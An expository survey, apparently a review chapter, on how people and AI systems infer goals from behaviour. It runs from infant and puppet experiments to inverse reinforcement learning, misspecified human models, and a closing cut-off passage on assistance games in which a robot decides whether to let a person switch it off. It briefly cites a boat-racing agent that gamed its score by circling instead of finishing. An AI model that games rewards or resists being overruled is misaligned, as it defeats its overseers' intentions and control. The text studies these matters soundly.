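In the first experiment, the researchers had not predicted which choice infants would watch for longer. They made that prediction for the other two, and they publicly registered the last experiment in advance. This answers the worry that they chose an interpretation to suit the direction of the result. However, the samples are small, and all three experiments came from the same research group.

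Changing the obstacle also rules out some simpler cues. For example, a steeper ramp did not mean a longer path, and a wider gap did not mean a higher jump. But infants could still be following a simple rule that an agent likes whatever it crossed the bigger obstacle to reach, which doesn't require subtracting costs from rewards. To address this, Liu and colleagues fitted several models to their own results and to earlier ones, including the barrier studies. Only the model that combined cost and reward in a utility accounted for all the findings. Models failed to account for some of them if they treated cost as distance, treated value as how often an agent picks something, or represented cost and reward without combining them.

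This argument favors the simpler explanation, since an infant with several separate rules could produce the same looking times. The result is still the best evidence that utility reasoning begins in the first year, because the infants had to use what they learned from differences in effort to predict a choice between options that took equal effort. It doesn't show what infants count as effort. They may be thinking of how tiring a jump feels or how much force it takes to move a body, and nobody has shown that they take mental effort into account at all.

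### Children watching puppets

Researchers can ask older children directly what an agent likes or can do. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested five- and six-year-olds. The experimenter explained that a puppet, Ernie, could easily climb a short box but found a tall one tiring. Ernie took a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on the short box, but he took the watermelon when the banana was on the tall box.

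Ernie had now chosen each fruit once. A child who treated every choice as a preference would conclude that he liked them equally, but 12 of the 16 children said that he liked the banana more. If all of them had guessed, 12 or more would have picked the banana about 4% of the time, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. Another 16 children saw the same choices with the fruit beside the boxes, where Ernie didn't have to climb for either. Only seven of them picked the fruit he had taken when the two were together. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report the same pattern in five-year-olds with a puppet who chose between crackers and cookies.

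An expectation of efficiency can't explain this, because both of Ernie's choices were efficient ways to get a piece of fruit. The children had to discount the choice he made when one fruit was harder to get. They may have used a rule such as "what he picks when both are easy to get is what he likes", which is consistent with reasoning about utilities but requires no arithmetic.

In a harder task, children had to make the reverse inference, using the puppets' known tastes to work out their abilities. They learned that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the short box, but took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. The experimenter then asked which puppet couldn't climb.

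Suppose a cookie on a tall box is worth 6 to Cookie Monster and a cracker on a short box is worth 2, while both are worth 4 to Grover. For a puppet who can climb, the effort of getting the treat takes away 3 on the tall box and 1 on the short one. A Cookie Monster who can climb is left with 3 from the cookie and 1 from the cracker, so he should go up. Grover is left with 1 from the cookie and 3 from the cracker, so he should stay down whether or not he can climb. When both puppets take the cracker, only Cookie Monster's choice is surprising for a good climber.

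Twelve of 16 children picked Cookie Monster. In a second version, in which Grover had the strong preference, 13 of 16 picked Grover, so children weren't just judging cookie eaters to be unfit. The two puppets had behaved identically and neither had tried to climb, so children couldn't have worked out the answer from the puppets' movements. They could have done so by considering which puppet had failed to get what he wanted. That reasoning still combines wants with costs, though only roughly.

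Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also had children set up a test. They told each child what a puppet liked best and asked where to put two objects, on a short box or a tall one, to find out whether the puppet could climb. Fourteen of 16 put the favourite on the tall box. This arrangement is informative because a puppet that can get its favourite from the short box has no reason to climb. But a child might also put the best prize at the top because games usually work that way, so this result is weaker evidence than the one with two puppets.

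### Ignorance and refusal

People often choose something and then regret it. This can happen under the naive utility calculus because people maximize the rewards they *expect*, which may differ from the rewards they get. Observers should therefore blame a bad choice on ignorance.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested four-year-olds with two unfamiliar fruits, a rambutan and an African cucumber. Two puppets both chose the rambutan, and one of them then said "yuck". The children correctly identified that puppet as the one who had never seen the fruits. If they knew which puppet was new to the fruits, they could also guess which one would say "yuck". The results were the same when the puppet changed its mind instead of expressing disgust.

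An expectation of efficiency alone doesn't predict these answers, because both puppets had reached for the fruit in the same way. But children may have learned from their own meals that unfamiliar food is often disappointing, which could also explain their answers. Memories of bad food wouldn't help children reason about ignorance of costs, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report that children drew similar inferences in that case.

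In a study of refusals, two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another take several attempts. The toddlers preferred to play with the more skilful puppet and judged it to be nicer. Then a parent needed help with the toy, and both puppets refused to help. The toddlers still preferred to play with the skilful puppet, but they judged the clumsy one to be nicer.

The toddlers seem to have held the refusal against the puppet that could have helped easily. If they had simply thought well of skilful puppets, their judgment of who was nicer wouldn't have changed. A friend who won't pass the salt seems rude for the same reason. The study compared only an easy task with a hard one, so the toddlers may have distinguished only roughly between "can't" and "won't", without judging degrees of effort.

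### When the cost is danger

The risk of something going wrong can be a reason not to act. In *What Could Go Wrong*, Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) tested whether 108 American adults and 36 children aged six and seven take this into account when they watch someone else act. A cartoon character jumped over trenches to reach objects. The trenches were equally wide, so every jump took the same effort, but falling into a deeper one would be worse.

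Adults and children both thought the character would feel worse about deeper trenches. Both also predicted that it would jump the shallower of two trenches, and they were more confident when the depths differed more. When Gjata and colleagues told them how much the character liked an object, both groups expected it to risk a deeper trench for one it liked more. These are all forward predictions, from wants and dangers to actions.

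The backward inference was much weaker. Participants saw the character jump a trench for an object and refuse to jump a slightly deeper one, and rated how much it liked the object. Adults' ratings rose by about 2.8 points out of 100 for each extra unit of depth, or roughly 11 points over the whole range of jumps. In the forward version, the depth adults expected the character to risk rose by about 71 points out of 100 as its liking went from lowest to highest. The two questions used different scales, so the comparison is rough. Children's ratings of liking did not rise with depth.

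Children of six and seven failed to infer value from danger, which is odd if infants of ten months can infer it from effort. Some children may have thought the question "How does she feel about this thing?" was about the jump. Another possible explanation is that the children rated one object at a time, while the infants compared two targets directly. Danger may also be harder to reason about than effort, because nobody falls and the observer has to imagine the fall. Until an experiment separates these explanations, the result counts against the claim that children can infer what people value from their actions as easily as they can predict actions from what people value.

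Even where the predictions worked, it is unclear what people had in mind. They might treat danger as a fixed penalty for an action, like effort:

U = R − C − D

Or they might weigh each possible outcome by its probability, as expected utility theory requires:

U = Σ P(outcomeᵢ) R(outcomeᵢ) − C

Under the second formula, a character who could not fall should not care how deep the trench is, though under the first it still might. Every trench was equally wide, so the chance of falling never varied and the experiments can't distinguish the two formulas. Observers may be averse to deep trenches on the character's behalf without calculating any expected utility.

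### Food trucks and hidden beliefs

Adults can give numerical ratings for dozens of scenes, so researchers can compare their answers with a model's predictions in detail. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, until he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

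Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. An observer who knew only that people take short routes to their goals would find the walk baffling, because the student ended up at a truck he could see from the start.

In this experiment, 16 people from a participant pool at MIT rated desires and beliefs in 73 such scenes. In a second experiment, 176 Americans had to infer the locations of three food carts from a person's path. They knew that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, that A or B might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best cart that was open. In one scene, he looked at the cart in the north, then at the one in the west, and returned to the north. Most participants worked out that B was in the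 north and A in the west. He had left the first cart, so it wasn't an open A. If the second had been C, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. Since he returned north instead, he must have found A in the west and seen that it was closed.

Baker and colleagues compared participants' average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three alternatives. Two were versions of the full model with a part removed. The third did not model the person's mind and predicted ratings directly from movement, such as whether the person walked towards or away from a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, in scenes the researchers had not used to adjust the model.

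| Model | What the student likes | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the cost of walking from the model made its predictions much worse for all three kinds of judgment, including judgments of what the student believed. This is good evidence that observers take effort into account, because a long walk to check a parking spot is informative only if walking is a nuisance. Movement alone predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, so those ratings do not by themselves show that people reason about minds. But movement alone was the worst of the four models at predicting desire ratings and did poorly on the hidden carts.

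The high correlation for desires mostly reflects the model's success at predicting a handful of broad patterns. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as the student going straight to the nearest truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the exact layout made almost no difference to people's ratings of what the student liked, and the model's finer predictions had no detectable relation to those ratings. The finer predictions were modestly related to people's ratings of the student's beliefs.

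Baker and colleagues also created five scenes in which the student's path fitted no rational plan, but left them out of the analysis. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to compare models that can only interpret rational behaviour, but observers' responses to these scenes would be the most interesting. Observers might search for a hidden reason, call the student confused or decline to explain his path. Only the search for a reason would be strong evidence that they expect rationality.

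Like a rational analysis, the model doesn't specify how people reach their conclusions. Planning under uncertainty is hard even for computers, and Baker and colleagues don't claim that participants considered every combination of beliefs and desires at once. For example, people might first guess what the student wants, then use that guess to work out what he must have believed.

In 2020, Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum extended this kind of comparison to scenes with several objects and sequences of actions. Their model also infers each agent's costs. They compared it with simplified versions and with special-purpose rules of thumb, and found that the full model accurately predicted people's judgments of costs and rewards.

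### Ranking 47 choices

Jern and colleagues studied how people infer preferences from choices between sets of items, rather than from walking routes. They showed participants 47 such choices made by other people and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular item. Rankings avoid the problem that one person's "very likely" may be another's "fairly likely". The participants' rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that infers preferences by assuming that people choose rationally, with some noise. Researchers have since given the same task to language models.

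An earlier paper, *Evaluating computational models of preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011), used a similar task to compare this approach with a rival that combines surface features of a decision, much as the older rules of social psychology did, without modelling how the chooser decided. The data favoured the approach that models the choice. The later paper also repeated and extended an experiment that the psychologist Darren Newtson published in 1974, which shows that the approach applies to results that the researchers did not collect to test it.

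Expecting efficient movement does not help with this task, because nobody moves. To rank the choices well, an observer has to consider what each person turned down and what else might have attracted them. The ranking supports the claim that observers expect people to choose what they like better, but it adds little to the evidence that observers subtract effort from reward, because it does not depend much on effort.

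### Inefficient people and biased people

People often dawdle, pace or take longer routes than they need to, yet observers still make sense of what they do. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that observers compare a person's movements with how that person usually moves. In one experiment, participants quickly learned an agent's peculiar way of moving and discounted it when they interpreted what the agent was doing. In another, participants described scenes in their own words. Whether they explained an extra movement by a goal depended on how efficient the agent usually was, not on how efficient the path itself was.

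Suppose Ana always weaves a little when she walks. Her colleague won't assume something caught her eye each time she swerves, but he would wonder about a swerve from someone who usually walks in a straight line. Allowing for such habits makes the theory more realistic but also weaker. If observers can accept any regular inefficiency as normal for a person, then much of what they expect comes from that person's habits, and rationality explains only the departures from them. The barrier experiments don't address this, because infants see each character for a few minutes and have little chance to learn its habits.

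People also expect others to reason badly in some ways. In 2002, the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues reported that people rate themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, a finding known as the bias blind spot. Because these ratings are comparative, people who give them could still believe that everyone is fairly rational and that they themselves are slightly more so. The finding also concerns opinions and judgments, while most of the experiments above concern food and toys.

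Even so, random noise describes such expectations poorly, because a bias skews errors in one direction. If Ana expects her manager to overrate his own proposals, she might explain this by saying that he wants the credit, which fits the utility calculus. But if she thinks that he sincerely misjudges the proposals, she needs a model of how people form mistaken beliefs. Because false beliefs and inconsistent choices over time are common, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman want systems that infer preferences to allow for them.

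Baker and colleagues suggest that the expectation of rationality is more accurate in some areas of life than in others. Moving through space to get food is an ancient problem that humans may well solve efficiently, so observers who assume efficiency will usually be right. Observers may then extend the assumption to areas where people choose badly. Baker and colleagues think this is why demonstrations of irrational choice surprise us so much, and that our surprise is perhaps the best evidence that we intuitively understand minds as rational.

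Surprise is weaker evidence than they suggest. Most people make the choices between lotteries that Allais described and see nothing wrong with them until someone does the calculation. They are often surprised by the conflict between their intuition and the formula, which could also surprise someone who had never expected people to maximize expected utility.

### Replication and the people tested

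Infant research has had at least one prominent failure to replicate. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who had watched one character push a climber up a hill and another push it down mostly reached for the helper. The ManyBabies project later repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories. About 49% of the infants in the final sample who had watched the climber chose the helper, as expected by chance.

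The failure to replicate the hill experiment doesn't refute the studies of efficiency or effort, because that experiment measured which character infants liked, not what they expected the characters to do. But Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the naive utility calculus to explain how people judge helpers from infancy onwards, and the evidence for the youngest ages is now weaker. The failure is also a reason for caution about other findings from a few dozen infants. The expectation of efficiency is better supported than the inference from effort to value, because researchers have found it at several ages and with several procedures.

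Most of these studies also tested similar people. The adults in the food-truck and danger experiments lived in the United States, and the children in the danger experiment came mostly from White families around Boston with college-educated parents. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that societies differ in how people take others' thoughts and intentions into account. In 2016, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues found that ten societies differed in how much a wrongdoer's intentions affected people's moral judgments. Anthropologists have also described Pacific communities whose members say that nobody can know what another person is thinking.

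Both findings are compatible with people in those places expecting others to act rationally. Someone can notice an intention and still think it irrelevant to blame, and people may refuse to talk about other minds out of politeness. The expectation of efficient movement seems most likely to be universal, since a detour wastes energy everywhere. What people seek or avoid depends more on local custom. An observer who doesn't know that guests are supposed to refuse the first offer of food will conclude that a guest who refuses isn't hungry.

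## What an AI system must assume to infer a person's goals

A human observer can draw on some experience of people, but Ana's café app has only the assumption its engineer gave it. The engineer has to decide what the app assumes about how users' actions depend on what they want. Systems like this usually infer goals with *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of algorithms that estimate a reward function from behaviour.

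### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Good reward functions are hard to write. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and got a high score by going in circles and crashing, without ever finishing the course. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes the behavior of someone who already behaves sensibly and infers the reward function they seem to be following.

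*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for inferring a reward function from a person's behavior. One is to imitate the person. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert driver can use any reward function that produces good driving. The other is to learn what the person likes, which requires the reward function that matches their actual preferences.

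The algorithms describe a person's situation as a Markov decision problem, like the mazes in the inverse-planning experiments, and usually add a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts for γ times its size, and a reward two steps away for γ² times:

total reward = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They assumed that the person acts optimally and looked for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. There are always many such functions. For example, if every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal. Early methods therefore chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour earned more reward than the alternatives by the widest margin.

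Assuming strict optimality can also lead to wrong inferences when people make occasional mistakes. Suppose Ana goes to the farther café on nine days and to the nearer one on the tenth, in identical circumstances. Both choices can be optimal only if she is exactly indifferent, but the nine visits suggest that she prefers the farther café. Later algorithms mostly replaced optimality with noisy rationality. In each state, they apply the softmax rule to the total reward Ana can expect from each action if she acts optimally afterwards. Under this rule, one visit to the nearer café only reduces the estimate of how much she prefers the farther one.

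In 2019 Jara-Ettinger argued that human mind-reading has the same form as inverse reinforcement learning. The naive utility calculus fits this description because it also infers goals from choices by inverting a model of how people choose. The parallel is useful to engineers who want to borrow from psychology. But if people and machines face the same problem, people's success at it doesn't explain how either solves it.

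### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. One is a reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

The proof assumes that the observer knows all of π, the person's policy, which is far more than any real observer knows. Such an observer can already predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer adds nothing. The observer must still divide π into a planner and a reward function, but any reward function will fit, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward function is.

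Suppose Ana always takes the orange when an orange and an apple are both within reach. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Ana's planner | Reward of orange, apple | What a helpful system would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the fruit with the highest reward | 1, 0 | The orange |
| Takes the fruit with the lowest reward | −1, 0 | The apple |
| Takes the orange whatever the rewards are | 0, 0 | Either |

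Moving the orange to a higher shelf helped Ana's colleague tell an easy climb from a hard one, but only because he assumed she was roughly rational. It can't show whether she is rational, because a planner that always does the worst thing, with the sign of every reward and penalty reversed, would make the same choice as a rational planner at every height. Asking Ana doesn't help either, because speaking is also an action, and if she reliably acted against her own wants, she would misreport them.

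A system that picks the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. *Regret* is the gap between the most reward a system could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that, whatever the system does for Ana, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the greatest possible regret. Since every reward function fits her behaviour, the system can't rule out that this one is hers.

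Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. To find out whether this would help, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Say that Ana's true planner and true reward function together take a million bits. Running one on the other gives her behaviour, so a program for her behaviour needs at most a few more bits, perhaps 100. With another 100 bits, a programmer can turn that program into any of these:

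- a planner that ignores rewards and simply outputs her behaviour
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for everything else
- the same pair with the planner and the rewards both reversed

Each therefore takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and could take far fewer than the true explanation. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward function is also easy, so an explanation in which Ana wants the opposite of everything she really wants is about as simple as the true one.

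This much is proven, provided that the programming language can express such operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. A strict preference for short programs could still distinguish two explanations whose lengths differ by a few bits. However, whether the true explanation or its reverse is shorter may depend on something as trivial as whether the language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum.

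Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a full account of someone's biases would have to be very detailed, explaining, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and haven't found one. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simple explanations might rule out the planner that ignores rewards, but it wouldn't rule out the reversed explanation, which would still be about as simple as the true one.

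Evidence from a person's brain might help an AI system infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who either wants to win money or wants to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him. She has a strong hand, Bob is behaving very confidently, and she stays in. If she stayed in because she calculated from the cards that her chances were good, she wants the money. If she stayed in because Bob's manner made her think she would probably lose, she wants to flatter him. But to learn her reasoning from her brain, an observer must first know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

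### Whether shared assumptions fill the gap

People can distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions, not learned by observation, about which rewards are likely and what behaviour is roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*.

Some of these assumptions may be part of what it means to want something. Under Cherniak's minimal requirement, someone who wants an apple will attempt at least some of the actions that would get her one. The reversed Ana attempts none, so it is doubtful that she wants an apple. This gives a reason to reject the planner that always does the worst thing, and probably the one that ignores rewards.

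Assuming that people are rational doesn't rule out the possibility that a person's only goal is to do exactly what she does. Someone with that goal would be perfectly rational and could never make a mistake. If Ana had that goal and put salt in her coffee, then she wanted salty coffee. To call that a slip, an observer also has to assume that people's wants are more general than their individual actions, for example that Ana wants her coffee to taste good.

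People can share an assumption that is false, as those who haven't studied physics often do about motion. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if "Ana wants an orange" partly meant that competent observers would say she wants one, but that is hard to believe when Ana hides what she wants.

People also agree about what is rational only in some cases, so an engineer who wants to build the human view of rationality into a system will find a shared view of choices about fruit, but not of lotteries. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational choice in Allais's lotteries and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

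The assumptions are hard to test. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider asking people to state their reward functions and checking whether a program can recover them from behaviour. That test would itself need an assumption about how accurately people report what they want. Much of the research therefore uses simulated people, whose rewards the researchers set themselves.

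Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers only what an outside observer can see. Ana also knows, if imperfectly, what it is like to want an orange, and if she assumes that other people resemble her, this gives her some evidence besides their behaviour. A café app has no such experience, so its engineer has to choose the assumptions, and they can be wrong.

### The price of leaving out temptation

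There is a plate of biscuits in Ana's office, and she takes one on 90% of the days she passes it. Under noisy rationality with k = 1, the odds of taking a biscuit are exp(A), where A is the reward of taking one minus the reward of leaving it. The odds are 9 to 1, so

A = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The app concludes that Ana is clearly better off with a biscuit and offers to order more. But suppose the sight and smell of the plate added 3 units to the biscuit's advantage of 2.2, through a momentary temptation she would rather not act on. Subtracting those 3 units leaves a considered preference of about −0.8, so she would prefer not to eat the biscuit. Without the temptation, she would take one on only 31% of days.

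More observations make this worse by narrowing the app's estimate around 2.2. The standard error is about 0.33 after 100 days and about 0.03 after 10,000 days. The app also correctly predicts that Ana will take a biscuit 90% of the time, so nothing in her record at the plate would alert the engineer to the problem.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, shows how such a conflict could produce a recognizable pattern. In his model, a fast, automatic system and a slower, deliberate one have different reward functions, and overruling the fast system takes effort. Someone on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The fast system's rewards are 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale, and the slow system's are −1 and 1. If each unit of reward that the fast system gives up costs ψ in effort, the values that determine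 the choice are

V(donut) = −1  V(kale) = 1 − ψ

With ψ = 3, kale is worth −2, so she eats the donut. Now suppose she chooses today what she will eat tomorrow, and the fast system multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.5 and the slow system by 0.9. The donut is worth −0.9 and the kale 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6, so she orders kale. A rational planner with one stable reward function and a constant discount rate would not eat donuts today and plan to eat kale tomorrow.

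Peysakhovich finds that when a person's choices come from both a slow, deliberate system and a fast, impulsive one, algorithms that assume a single rational planner can get her goals wrong and recommend changes that make her worse off. He also adapts a standard algorithm to recover her goals correctly. Whether she is worse off depends on his assumption that the slow system's rewards are her true utility. This is plausible for a diet, but someone whose deliberate system favors answering emails at midnight might be better off giving in to temptation. The choice of system is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so no amount of data on what a person chooses could settle it.

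### How wrong the model of a person can be

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so engineers need to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Two groups have given rather different answers.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins by showing that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a system can have an almost perfect model of how a person acts and still infer a reward function that is about as wrong as possible. Suppose the only action in the data is a turn of exactly 12.3 degrees. A driver with one particular reward function might make that turn far more often than the model predicts and otherwise behave as predicted. Her overall behavior would barely differ from the model's predictions, because 12.3 degrees is a tiny part of the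 range, but the system would infer the wrong reward function from that turn.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the driver's quirk has to coincide with the data. Their good news is a bound that applies on average:

expected squared error in reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones, given her true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that behaviour responds steadily to reward. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Many simple biases satisfy this assumption, but Hong and colleagues describe a navigation problem that violates it.

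The example of Ana's biscuits is consistent with the bound. For someone with her considered preference, the app's model predicts a biscuit on 31% of days, but the real figure is 90%, so the model is badly wrong. The app can't detect this error because it has no information about her considered preference.

They tested the bound on simulated people in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then moved the system's model of them step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The closer the model got to the imitation, the more accurately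 the system located the landing pad the players were aiming for. This is encouraging, but everyone in Lunar Lander wants to reach the pad, so the system only had to work out where it was, which is much easier than working out what a person wants.

Skalse and Abate ask instead when a system can be certain of learning a reward function with the same best course of action as the true one. A system that assumes optimality has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A system that assumes noisy rationality keeps the guarantee even if people's errors don't follow the softmax rule, as long as in every situation they sometimes take each action and take the best one most often. Even this weaker condition fails in the biscuit example, because Ana's most frequent choice is the one she would rather not make.

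Ranking every possible course of action correctly is a stricter goal. To achieve it, the system must be right about everything except k. For example, if it assumed k = 2 for someone without temptations, it would double all her rewards without changing their order.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how different two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically. They prove that if a system is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what each action leads to, it cannot guarantee that the distance between the reward function it infers and the true one is below 0.5, which they call very large.

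To see how a tiny error could matter so much, suppose Ana turns down an offer because accepting it has a reward of −0.92. Her discount rate is 0.90, but the system assumes 0.91. It then can't distinguish her real reward function from one in which accepting brings 920 now and costs 1,012 at the next step:

assumed rate: 920 − 0.91 × 1,012 = −0.92

real rate: 920 − 0.90 × 1,012 = 9.2

If the system chooses the second reward function and someone later corrects its discount rate, it will accept the offer for Ana. If it had used the right rate from the beginning, it would have rejected that reward function, because the two together imply that Ana would have wanted to accept. Engineers can't easily avoid the problem by measuring discount rates, since published estimates for people vary widely.

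The theorem proves that a bad result is possible, not that it is common. The example requires two huge rewards that almost cancel, so an engineer could rule it out by assuming that rewards are modest. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true one is still among them. Hong and colleagues' simulations had only one unknown number, so they could not include rewards that cancel.

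The two groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in the reward functions, so they count rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same biscuit as very close, even though these lead to opposite actions. Their measure also puts rewards of 1 and 100 far apart when both lead to the same action. Skalse and Abate's measure avoids these problems. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't show how often a realistic system with thousands of unknown rewards would go wrong. Running tests, as Hong and colleagues did, is a better way to find out, but they tested only small problems.

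### When irrational behaviour tells an observer more

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person's goals can be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's.

Suppose the orange is worth 1 more than the apple to Ana and 3 more to her colleague. If both are perfectly rational, both always take the orange, and an observer learns only that they prefer it. If both are noisily rational with k = 1, Ana takes the orange 73% of the time and her colleague 95%, so an observer can infer how strong each preference is from how often each person mistakenly takes the apple.

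To test this more widely, Chan and colleagues simulated people in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions. They gave the simulated people various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and told the observer exactly which bias each person had. With enough data, every bias except one based on prospect theory had some strength at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a fully rational one.

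A simulation of a driver joining a motorway gave a similar result. The observer needed about 1.39 units of information to be certain which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed only 0.004 units, because she merged in much the same way whichever reward function she had. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70, because she swerved past the car in front if she cared enough about speed and merged if she didn't.

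All of this depends on the observer knowing the bias. When the observer treated biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, suppose the app starts with even odds that Ana's considered advantage from a biscuit is 2.2 or −0.8, and the true value is −0.8. Ana then takes a biscuit on nine days out of ten. If the app doesn't account for temptation, it will favour 2.2 by more than 2,000 to 1, so it would have done better to ignore her behaviour and stay at even odds.

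A roughly correct model was often good enough. In many of the simulations, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength, or that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is probably the most useful result for engineers, though it comes from 2021 simulations of small worlds. It also assumes that somebody has told the system which type of bias to look for, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the system can't learn this from behaviour alone.

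### People who act in order to be understood

So far Ana has just been getting her lunch, but people behave differently when they know someone is trying to learn from them. Chan and colleagues point out that the behaviour that earns the most reward is generally not the behaviour that reveals the most about rewards. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating something to a robot.

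Suppose a snack app offers Ana a plain chocolate bar or a chocolate bar with nuts. She is known to like chocolate, and the app assigns a 50% probability to her liking nuts too and 50% to her being indifferent to them. If she is indifferent, both bars are worth 1 to her. If she likes nuts, the nut bar is worth 2 and the plain bar is still worth 1. With k = 1, she chooses the plain bar 50% of the time if she is indifferent to nuts and 27% of the time if she likes them. If she chooses the plain bar, the probability that she is indifferent to nuts therefore rises from 50% to 65%.

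Now suppose she is choosing to show the app what she likes. She will always pick the nut bar if she likes nuts and the plain bar if she doesn't care for them, since picking the nut bar would then give the wrong impression. An app that takes this into account can determine with certainty from one choice whether she likes nuts.

The worse mistake is for the app to assume Ana is communicating when she is just having a snack. Whenever she takes the plain bar, it then infers with certainty that she doesn't care for nuts, and it will be wrong 35% of the time. If she is trying to communicate and the app assumes she is just having a snack, it reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence. For this reason, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argued in 2019 that a literal reading is the safer default when it is unclear which kind of behaviour a system is observing.

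Sometimes people have no clear preference to communicate. Developers of language models often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a model of human preferences on the replies. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people who have to choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. For example, one answer might be kinder and the other more accurate, and Ana may be unable to say which matters more. If she picks each half the time, noisy rationality implies that they are equally good. But then a slight improvement in one should make her prefer it, and it won't if she can't compare them. Letting her answer "I can't say" would give the system information that it can't recover from her forced choices.

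### Rationality and deference

A system's assumptions about human rationality also affect whether it lets people overrule it. Researchers study this with *assistance games*, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot's sole aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns from what the person does.

In the version that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose a robot is thinking of booking Ana a holiday that is worth either 10 or −10 to her. It gives the good outcome a probability p, and it believes that Ana would make the right decision with probability q. The expected rewards are

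book now = 10 × (2p − 1)

ask Ana = 10 × (p + q − 1)

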